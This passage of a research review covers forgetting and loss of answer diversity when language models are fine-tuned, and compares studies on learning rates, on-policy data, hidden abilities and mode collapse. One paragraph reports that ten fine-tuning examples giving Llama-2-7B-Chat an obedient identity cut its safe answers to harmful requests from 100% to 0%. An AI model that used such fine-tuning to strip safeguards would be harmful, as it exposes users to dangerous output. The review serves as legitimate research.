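| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

The higher learning rate raised medical accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31 points. A developer who looked only at the medical scores would usually have chosen it. Lin and colleagues point out that many studies that reported severe forgetting used rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or more.

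Fine-tuning at a low learning rate did not prevent all forgetting. When the researchers averaged the weights of the Gemma model trained this way with those of the original, its general score rose from 67.3% to 76.4%, so the fine-tuning had probably lowered that score by at least nine points. The averaging also cut its medical score to 25.7%.

Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, came to a different conclusion about learning rates. They trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using between 16 and 256 examples, and tested whether it could still answer factual questions. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the model quickly learned to label words but lost the ability to answer questions. When given other tasks, it sometimes labelled the words of the instructions instead of following them. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, it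 learned less well and still forgot much of what it knew. At 10⁻⁴, it avoided severe forgetting but failed to learn the task.

The two studies used very different settings. Bohnet and colleagues' lowest learning rate was 100 times Lin and colleagues' low rate and 20 times the rate that Lin and colleagues found harmful, although this comparison is rough because a rate's effect also depends on the optimiser and other settings. The amount of data also differed. With 64 examples in batches of eight, the model gets only eight updates per pass through the data, so at a low rate it can learn little without many passes. With 10,000 examples, it can take many small steps. Bohnet and colleagues also deliberately avoided early stopping and extensive tuning because they wanted to compare standard configurations, so some untested setting might have taught the model the task without severe forgetting.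 Their results show that lowering the rate may not rescue training on a tiny dataset, but they do not contradict the finding that it helps on a larger one.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four base models, each with about a billion parameters, on conversations from Anthropic at different learning rates. They compared models at the same training loss, meaning the models fitted the examples equally well, to rule out that lower rates help only because the model learns less. All of the models lost some general ability, but at any given loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more. The learning rate therefore affects which solution a model reaches as well as how fast it gets there.

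### Why large steps do more damage

Rofin and colleagues explain this by examining a single update. As the update grows, each further increase in its size lowers the training loss by less, but the model's internal representations keep moving away from the original at a roughly constant rate. The researchers measured this movement as the angle between the main directions of the network's activity before and after training.

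Suppose a small update lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while an update twice as large lowers the loss by 0.16 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.80 takes eight small updates, which rotate the representations by 8 degrees in total, or five large ones, which rotate them by 10. The large updates reach the same loss in fewer steps but change the network more.

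Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Under their assumptions, if fine-tuning improves the model's fit to the new data by Δ, the harm to its fit on general text is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone, so the formula does not promise that a low enough rate removes all the harm. It also gives only an upper limit, and the actual harm could be much smaller.

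The constants depend largely on the number of tokens in each example that the model finds improbable. According to the same analysis, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of such tokens per example. A quarter as many improbable tokens therefore allows steps twice as large. This agrees with another experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which models learned to judge whether a product matched a shopper's search. Models trained on the label alone tolerated a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ about as well as 10⁻⁶, but models that also had to reproduce a written explanation did not.

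### Giving less weight to improbable tokens

This analysis led Lin and colleagues to a method called token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss by

w = p^(1/τ)

Here p is the model's current probability for the token, and τ controls how sharply the weight falls for improbable tokens. Ordinary SFT pushes an example token's logit up by 1 − p, and TALR with τ = 1 changes this to p(1 − p). The push falls from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, from 0.5 to 0.25 for one with probability 0.5, and only from 0.1 to 0.09 for one with probability 0.9. TALR recalculates the weights at every step, so a token's weight rises as its probability does, and a minimum weight ensures that every token still contributes to training.

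At the higher learning rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the medical score from 55.8% to 54.2%. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored 69.2% on general tasks and 53.4% on medical ones, so reducing the learning rate preserved much more general ability than TALR did. At the lower rate, TALR raised the general score by 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.4 for Qwen3-4B and 4.2 for Gemma3-4B, but lowered the medical score by an average of 3.3 points.

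Some loss of medical accuracy is expected, because improbable tokens often carry what the model needs to learn. In one training example, the model gave a low probability to the number in a conversion factor between drug doses. Most other tokens were easy to predict, with median probabilities close to 1. Reducing the influence of surprising tokens protects the model from unfamiliar phrasing but also slows its learning of unfamiliar facts. Lin and colleagues tested other remedies, including LoRA and a penalty on changes to the weights, and none removed the trade-off. Their comparison is not a fair test of LoRA, which barely learned the task at these learning rates. Bohnet and colleagues trained LoRA at a learning rate at least a thousand times higher.

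### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

How much a model forgets also depends on its pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before instruction tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was about 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on a test of school science. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

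For each copy, they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task. Lin and colleagues showed that this rule can select a rate that causes needless forgetting, so a lower rate might have reduced the drop in the science test score. The learning rate is a less convincing explanation for the lower AlpacaEval score, because AlpacaEval measures what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

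Springer and colleagues also pretrained much smaller models from scratch, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models pretrained on more tokens. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this added harm, but beyond a certain point, more pretraining made the models worse after noise was added. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and at higher rates the decline began after less pretraining.

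Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility to developers lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. A lower rate lets the model settle in a sharper region of the loss, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, so fine-tuning does more damage. However, Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, and those pretrained for longer were still more fragile. The final rate therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although a longer run also spends more steps at low rates.

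It is unclear how much this matters for larger models. OLMo-7B showed no overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B began to show it at about 2,500. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. If this ratio determines when overtraining begins, some widely used models could be close to that point, but these experiments do not establish that it does.

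### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) and found a possible way to predict forgetting without testing every old ability. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and compared the best combinations of new and old performance each method reached. RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only by forgetting old ones, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

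They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the KL divergence from the original model to the tuned one, averaged over prompts from the new task:

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

where π₀ is the original model's distribution over answers and π is the tuned model's. The measure needs no data from the old tasks.

To test this thoroughly, they used a toy problem in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (measured by R²), whether the network had learned by SFT or RL. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending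 on how they measured it, and changes in the network's internal activity explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

The toy problem also shows that two solutions that both score 100% can lie at very different distances from the original model. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.50, "8" 0.09, "0" 0.01 and "9" 0.40. The nearest distribution with only correct answers drops "9" and scales up the rest in proportion, which gives "4" a probability of 0.83, "8" 0.15 and "0" 0.02. Its KL divergence from the original, averaged over the new answers, is log(1/0.60) ≈ 0.51. If the training examples label every even digit "0", the network must put all its probability on "0", and the divergence rises to log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6.

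Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on an "oracle" training set built from the nearest correct distribution, and the network forgot less than it did under RL. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the choice between SFT and RL, because the researchers changed only the answers and forgetting fell. But they could build this set only for the toy problem, where the nearest solution can be calculated exactly.

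The relationship is weaker in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their smaller models, methods and tasks. Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost 14 points on other tasks after training on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, although the divergence was only 3.0. After RL on arithmetic puzzles, it lost 0.9 points with a divergence of 34.9. A developer could use KL divergence to compare two versions of a model trained on the same task, but no single value is safe for every task.

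### Why a model's own answers cause less forgetting

RL could owe its advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained, or to the way it lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these explanations by testing four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model being trained | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
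| Answers from elsewhere | More forgetting | More forgetting |

The difference in forgetting came from the source of the answers. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of their RL method. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, training still caused very little forgetting in most cases. A simpler RL algorithm taught the model less but also caused much less forgetting than SFT.

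One possible reason is how the loss changes the model's logits. As in the earlier worked example, SFT pushes the logit of each possible next token by t − p, its target minus its current probability. If the examples are fresh samples from the model, t equals p on average, so the updates cancel out. When a model trains only on its own correct answers, the updates therefore fade as it stops making mistakes. When the answers come from another source, the updates continue after the model has solved the task, because it has not yet copied their wording.

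Researchers call SFT mode-covering because its KL divergence penalises a model for missing any mode, or peak, in the data's distribution. They call RL mode-seeking because it can ignore some of the peaks. This creates an apparent puzzle, since it implies that SFT should preserve old abilities better than RL.

Chen and colleagues use a simple simulation to explain why the usual argument, that SFT should forget less than RL, often fails. They represent the ideal model as a curve with two humps, a large one at −3 for old abilities and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. They then train a simpler curve until its overlap with the new hump has risen by 0.9, and measure how much overlap it loses with the old one. A trained curve with only one hump has to move or stretch to reach the new task. In this case, the SFT-like method loses 0.64 of the old overlap and the RL-like method loses 0.70, as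 the usual argument predicts.

The result reverses if the curve starts with two humps, one near the old abilities and a smaller one at 0.5. The SFT-like method now loses 0.12, while the RL-like method moves the smaller hump towards the new task and leaves the larger one almost unchanged. SFT's examples all come from the new task, so it can fit them better by taking probability away from the old hump, and no example penalises this. The RL-like method keeps sampling from the old hump, which already matches the target, so these samples create no pressure to change it. When the new hump is farther away, the RL-like method starts to forget as well.

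The simulation leaves out prompts. A real model already gives different answers to a request for code and a medical question, and training on one harms its answers to the other because both depend on the same weights. The two humps therefore give an intuition for the results but do not explain how the damage happens inside a network.

Training a model on its own answers does not always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers that the original model had written before training began. *RL's Razor* implies that these should be close to ideal, since keeping only a model's correct answers gives the correct distribution nearest to the original. Yet Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on such answers to general-knowledge questions. Its KL divergence from the original model was also large, so the training must have moved it well beyond the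 distribution its examples came from. It may have memorised particular wordings, since it was trained on at most five answers per question with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. When the researchers instead collected new answers from the model before each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent.

### SFT with settings chosen to preserve old abilities

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that learning rates explain much of the difference that others had attributed to on-policy data. They repeated Chen and colleagues' most severe case of forgetting, in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched RL's gain with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower rate on one of their own SFT variants and found that it reduced both forgetting and learning, even with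 more passes through the data. Batch size may partly explain the different results, because smaller batches give the model more updates per pass.

Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that learns from example answers. The model writes its own answer, and a second copy, which has the example answer in its prompt, supplies the probabilities that the first copy should give to each token. The researchers chose settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task to the change in old abilities. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points:

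| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Use of software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT did about as well as SDFT on the first two tasks. In chemistry, choosing settings only for performance on the new task would have increased SFT's gain by 2.2 points and its drop on other tasks by 7.1 points. SFT did worse than SDFT on the bar exam, where it could gain only 7.3 points with the drop limited to 3 points, compared with 18.5 for SDFT. SDFT also worked well over a wider range of learning rates, so on-policy data still make forgetting easier to avoid.

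These results weaken the claim that SFT causes forgetting because the model doesn't generate the training answers itself, but they do not fully refute *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues already compared the best of many settings and used a smaller model. A direct test would repeat their comparison with the lower learning rates and smaller batches that worked for Joshi and colleagues.

A developer cannot easily spot the problem from the training run. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and the size of the weight changes, and neither distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the others. Stopping early would not have prevented the damage, which began early in training. Testing old abilities was more useful. Tests in three categories (general knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as tests in all nine, on every task.

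Scores fell mostly on tests that required the model to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a reply that followed instructions. Scores on tests with fixed answer options, including tests of general knowledge and common sense, were much more stable. The models may have kept much of their knowledge but become worse at producing a usable answer. However, the two groups of tests also measure different abilities, which could also explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats to find out which explanation is right.

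## Whether lost abilities are erased or only hidden

A fine-tuned model may fail at a task it could do before either because training erased the ability from its weights or because the ability is still there but the model does not use it by default.

Hidden abilities are easier to restore than erased ones. If a change of prompt restores an ability without giving away the solution, the weights must have held it all along. A little extra training is almost as good a test, provided the training material could not have taught the ability. For example, if a model can solve olympiad problems again after training on a few dozen chat answers, it must have kept the mathematical ability, because those answers could not have taught it.

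### Recovering facts that the retraining left out

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

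To find out whether the facts had survived, they took copies of the model from throughout this training, retrained each copy on questions about half of the people in the first group, and tested it on the other half. Because the two halves shared no people, retraining could restore the model's ability to answer but could not teach it the answers being tested. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% in the final copy, which had answered only about 20% of questions correctly before retraining.

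The same researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, totally obedient identity. Its rate of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning it on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the ability was only hidden, because the ten refusals showed exactly the behaviour being tested, and a model might learn to refuse from ten examples even if nothing remained of its earlier safety training.

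### Training on another model's answers

Nobody has a full list of what a real model knows, so researchers have to study lost abilities less directly. In off-model SFT, a student model learns from answers written by a different model, the teacher. In experiments from May 2026, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek students this way on answers to everyday chat prompts from Alpaca. Scores mostly held up on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and IFEval (following instructions). On competition and olympiad mathematics, some students did much worse, especially on the harder problems. Removing the few mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference. Each test had 200 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and only the large losses are good evidence of a real decline.

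The teacher's ability seemed to matter somewhat. Even chat answers could reveal how capable their writer is, so a student that imitates a weaker teacher might become weaker itself. But Qwen models also got worse at mathematics after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, and a line fitted across all the teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when the two were equally capable.

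de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, controlled the content more tightly. They started with one set of answers by GPT-4.1, had different models rewrite them, and trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version. GPT-4.1's rewrites lowered the student's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, more than the student's own rewrites did. Rewrites by Anthropic's Sonnet 5 lowered it too, while those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, did about as little harm as the student's own. A teacher's similarity to the student therefore seems to matter more than its strength. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites also taught the intended behaviour more strongly than the student's did, so they may have done more harm partly because they changed the model more.

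### Improbable text or damaged weights

The damage could also come from text to which the student assigns low probability, since this produces the largest updates. A token's perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the reference solutions to a set of Python problems. Its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 34.7% relative to their starting values. The researchers then ignored every training token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens. The average drop on other tasks shrank to 0.2%, and the model's Python score rose slightly.

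In the chat experiments, by contrast, the perplexity of the teacher's answers was only weakly related to the damage. Training on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher did much less harm than training on its chat answers, even though the student assigned the numbers lower probability.

Both results make sense if the harm comes from imitating another writer's way of reasoning. Tokens that carry an unfamiliar style tend to be improbable, so masking improbable tokens also removes much of the style. Number lists are improbable but contain no reasoning to imitate. They are an imperfect control, though, because nearly random numbers also give the model little consistent pattern to learn, and their updates may largely cancel out.

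A third possibility is that fine-tuning acts like random noise in the weights, which should harm the model in every context. To test this, the researchers trained student models on a mixture of the students' own answers, labelled mode A in the system prompt, and a teacher's answers, labelled mode B. Mathematics scores fell in mode B but not in mode A. The weights were the same in both modes, so the label determined whether the model used its full ability. This is strong evidence against general damage from noise. It does not prove that the ability would survive ordinary off-model SFT, because half of the training in this experiment used the students' own answers, which helped to preserve it.

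### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers tentatively concluded that off-model SFT makes a student reason in a style it is bad at using. Qwen models normally use mathematical notation and structured formatting in their work, but they stopped after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which seldom uses either in chat. A poor reasoning style does little harm on multiple-choice questions, which need only a one-token answer, but a long solution depends on that style at every step.

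The best evidence that the lost abilities were hidden rather than erased is that the loss was easy to reverse. The researchers trained the damaged student models on a small number of chat answers that the same models had written before the off-model SFT. Mathematics scores usually recovered quickly, even though the answers were unrelated to the benchmarks.

Prefilling, in which someone supplies the opening of an answer and the model continues it, also helped. With openings written by the original Qwen model, the damaged Qwen improved much faster than Llama models did, so its gains did not come only from mathematics already done in the openings.

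Students that can reason before answering also lost less when the training covered only their final answers, not their reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers put ten of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them for the test, so that the student could match the teacher's style with less lasting change. This reduced the damage in the largest Qwen model and the DeepSeek model, but reduced it less in Llama-70B and the smallest Qwen.

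An unusual tone alone is not enough to cause the problem. When the researchers told models to answer like pirates and then trained the same models on those answers without the instruction, mathematics scores hardly changed. The harmful part of a teacher's style therefore seems to be how it works through a problem, and a model can change its tone while still working through problems in its own way.

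de la Fuente and Conmy found a similar pattern in a larger model. Qwen3-32B lost accuracy on GPQA after training on answers in which Claude applied a philosophy of impermanence. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated instructions prevented most of the loss. Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not, so extra practice on general requests cannot explain the benefit.

### Where recovery falls short

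After full fine-tuning, the Qwen students regained all of their lost performance, but Llama-70B did not. Llama-70B had also become worse in both modes of the two-mode experiment, as we would expect if some of its ability had been erased. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems, which might have restored the ability through practice, worked for some students but not others.

Another test gave the original Qwen-30B and its damaged version up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem. The gap between their pass@k scores narrowed as the number of attempts grew, but did not close. This shows that the damaged model could still find many of the solutions, but not that its ability was intact, because the gap can narrow even between models of different ability. If one model solves a problem 40% of the time and another 20%, the gap is 20 points with one attempt and under 3 points with 16, since both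 are then almost certain to succeed at least once.

Retraining can rebuild an ability as well as reveal it. Even training on chat answers from the original model might pull the weights back towards their old values, and so repair damage to abilities that the answers don't involve. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the amount of data was small. A useful control would be to give the same retraining to a similar model that never had the ability and see whether it improves as fast.

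### Inferring the wrong task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) had already proposed a more general account in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. As Harmon and colleagues summarise it, fine-tuning skews which task the model infers from a prompt and does not erase its abilities. As in the earlier arithmetic example, accuracy is then a weighted average:

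accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the probability that the model treats a mathematics problem as mathematics, a is its accuracy when it does, and b is its accuracy when it treats the problem as ordinary chat. Suppose a is 80% and b is 20%. If fine-tuning lowers q from 0.9 to 0.3, accuracy falls from 74% to 38%, although the model is as good at mathematics as before. A prompt that makes the task unmistakable raises q again, but it would not help if fine-tuning had lowered a instead.

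Both q and a can fall, and a single benchmark score cannot distinguish a fall in one from a fall in the other. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their count of forgotten questions has this limit.

### Solutions that come and go during training

A comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning misses abilities that appear partway through and then vanish. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, tested models at several checkpoints and counted the questions that a model answered correctly at some checkpoint but wrongly at the end. They call this temporal forgetting. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with SFT, the percentages of correct answers were:

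| Test | At the end | At one checkpoint or more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 16.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.1 | 55.8 | 15.7 |
| GPQA | 25.3 | 81.4 | 56.1 |

Across all the models, the difference ranged from 6.4 to 56.1 points. The abstract describes these figures as shares of the final errors, but by the paper's definition they are shares of all the questions.

The GPQA figure is probably mostly due to lucky guesses. The questions have four options, and the final score is what guessing would produce. A model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints, the number saved in the reinforcement-learning runs, would be right at least once on 90% of the questions. Guessing matters much less on the two mathematics tests, but a model that solves a problem only some of the time will also seem to gain and lose the ability to solve it.

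Stronger evidence comes from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues compared 64 attempts per problem from its final checkpoint with 64 attempts spread over eight checkpoints. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, spreading the attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once by more than 19 percentage points. Luck affects both sets of attempts equally, so the checkpoints must have differed in which problems they could solve. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about six problems.

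*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether later training can restore an ability that SFT first improves and then damages. The models had to combine four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. In training, every picture card counted as 10, while an altered test counted jacks, queens and kings as 11, 12 and 13. Llama's accuracy on the altered test peaked early in SFT and then fell, while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising.

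Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss, but only if it started from the middle of the SFT run, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule. Outside that range, there were too few successes or failures to learn from. Even when reinforcement learning worked, the model rarely exceeded its earlier peak.

Broader training in mathematical reasoning produced a similar pattern. Qwen-2.5-7B's average score on other kinds of test fell from a peak of 55.3% to 51.1% by the end of SFT, and reinforcement learning raised it to 54.6%. The 3-billion-parameter version fell from 46.4% to 42.0% and recovered only to 43.6%.

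### How long a hidden ability lasts

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that an ability can be hidden first and erode later. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand into several equivalent sequences, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of those sequences. The models soon stopped producing the missing sequences, but could still interpret them in a prompt until they had been trained for far longer.

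The researchers trace the difference to two kinds of movement in the weights. Updates that push in a consistent direction move the weights a distance proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. Random fluctuations partly cancel, so they move the weights only in proportion to η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore proportional to

D/η for consistent updates, and (D/η)² for random ones

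Cutting the learning rate tenfold should delay the change in behaviour by a factor of 10 and the erosion of the old ability by a factor of 100. Experiments at three learning rates agreed with this. A low rate therefore gives a developer much more time to change the default behaviour before the old ability starts to erode.

Luo and colleagues saw the same sequence in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately when French text returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much more slowly when the text returned later. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a larger model trained on ordinary code, the researchers found these two timescales only in limited cases.

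Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how training can hide many facts at once. Learning a set of new facts can push the representations of old facts in a common direction, towards the new answers. For example, the right answer to an old question might have a logit of 5, and a wrong answer of a kind common in the new data might have a logit of 3. If training adds 3 to the wrong answer's logit, raising it to 6, the model gives the wrong answer, but subtracting that 3 restores the right one.

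In OLMo 2 1B, removing the single largest direction of change from each weight matrix in the model's main layers restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new ones. The edit did not reverse a slower loss that was specific to each fact.

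### What the user gets

Users of a fine-tuned model get its default answers. If they have never seen the original model's answers, they have no reason to suspect that a better prompt exists. Most also cannot retrain the model or prefill its answers with text from the original. Some workarounds require neither, such as letting the model write freely and then revise, but users have to know to try them.

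Repeated attempts can make up for part of the loss. If fine-tuning lowers the chance of solving a problem from 40% to 20%, two attempts succeed at least once 36% of the time, and three succeed at least once 49% of the time. The user needs three attempts to do better than one attempt with the original model, and must also be able to tell which answer is right.

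## The narrowing of the range of answers

Repeated attempts at a problem help only if they differ. Sixteen copies of the same wrong answer are no more useful than one, and a writer who asks for sixteen story ideas gains little from sixteen wordings of one idea. Several groups of researchers have found a large loss of this variety in post-trained models. They call it diversity collapse or mode collapse.

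### Wording, meaning and logical content

Answers to the same prompt can differ in several ways. "The train was late" and "The train did not arrive on time" differ in wording but mean almost the same thing. "The train was late" and "The bus was full" differ in meaning, but both can be true. "The train was late" and "The train was on time" share most of their words but contradict each other.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the study of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, has a separate measure for each kind of difference:

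- For wording, the researchers count the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of answers and divide by the number that random drawing would give. This stops longer answers from scoring higher just because they are longer.
- For meaning, a small network turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Semantic variety is the average distance between pairs of answers. It is 0 if they all mean the same and close to 1 if they have nothing in common.
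- For logical content, a classifier judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 if the answers imply one another, about 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh agreement.

The researchers also use the semantic distances to calculate the Vendi score, which is the effective number of different answers. If a model writes one story eight times and an unrelated story eight times, the Vendi score is 2. Semantic variety is 0.53, because 64 of the 120 pairs of answers contain both stories.

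### An early case and a mistaken cause

One early account of the problem was Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer to the question, often giving the tokens in its reply probabilities above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly.

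In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and raising it to 1.9 soon produced word salad, because a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.99 and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally, the unsuitable tokens together have a probability of about 70% at temperature 1.9. Changing the prompt worked better. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 chose its numbers more evenly than davinci did, so the narrow range was partly a default that a prompt could change.

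In the post's original title, Janus attributed the mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI then explained that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top rating. The case therefore became evidence about SFT, though it is not very clear. Jan Leike of OpenAI said in the discussion that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If RLHF had been used on some of them, SFT may only have passed on their behaviour.

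A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, had no such preference for 97. A commenter objected that text-davinci-003's poems were much more alike than text-davinci-002's. Measuring a model's uncertainty about the next token can miss this kind of similarity, because a model can vary its wording at every step and still end every story with a wedding. Outsiders could not settle the question without the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

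### Variety at each stage of Olmo 3's training

The Olmo 3 checkpoints make that comparison possible. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They removed any reasoning before the final answer. The table gives changes in average semantic variety as percentages of the base model's:

| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety remaining |
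|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93 |

SFT for the Think version used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers attribute the large loss of variety to how similar the two teachers' answers were. SFT for the Instruct version used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without step-by-step reasoning.

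The Instruct figure of −38 is relative to the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so it raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's. This is evidence that the training data matter more than the method. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two datasets also differ in subject and format. It also does not show how much variety a base model would lose if trained directly on the broader data.

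Direct reinforcement learning changed most of the RL-Zero models very little, so it is unsurprising that they kept their variety. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One RL-Zero model improved greatly after longer training on code, solving 66.5% of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its answers as a whole remained as varied as before, but the semantic variety of its correct programs fell from the base model's 0.123 to 0.071.

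To test whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing, the researchers made the Think models answer immediately. On most tasks variety stayed about as low, and they concluded that the loss lies in the weights. Summaries of Reddit posts were an exception. Their variety rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, but their quality fell sharply, so part of the increase may be a greater variety of bad summaries.

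### Removed errors and real narrowing

A fall in variety can be an improvement. Suppose a base model answers a problem 16 times, with eight identical correct answers and eight different mistakes. Training that removes the mistakes also removes all the variety, and nothing of value has gone. The researchers therefore measured semantic variety twice, once among all the answers and once among the correct ones. These are the results for the base model and Think's SFT checkpoint:

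| Task | All answers, base → SFT | Correct answers, base → SFT | Fall among correct answers as a share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.061 | 0.135 → 0.060 | 68% |
| Competition algebra | 0.146 → 0.054 | 0.119 → 0.051 | 74% |
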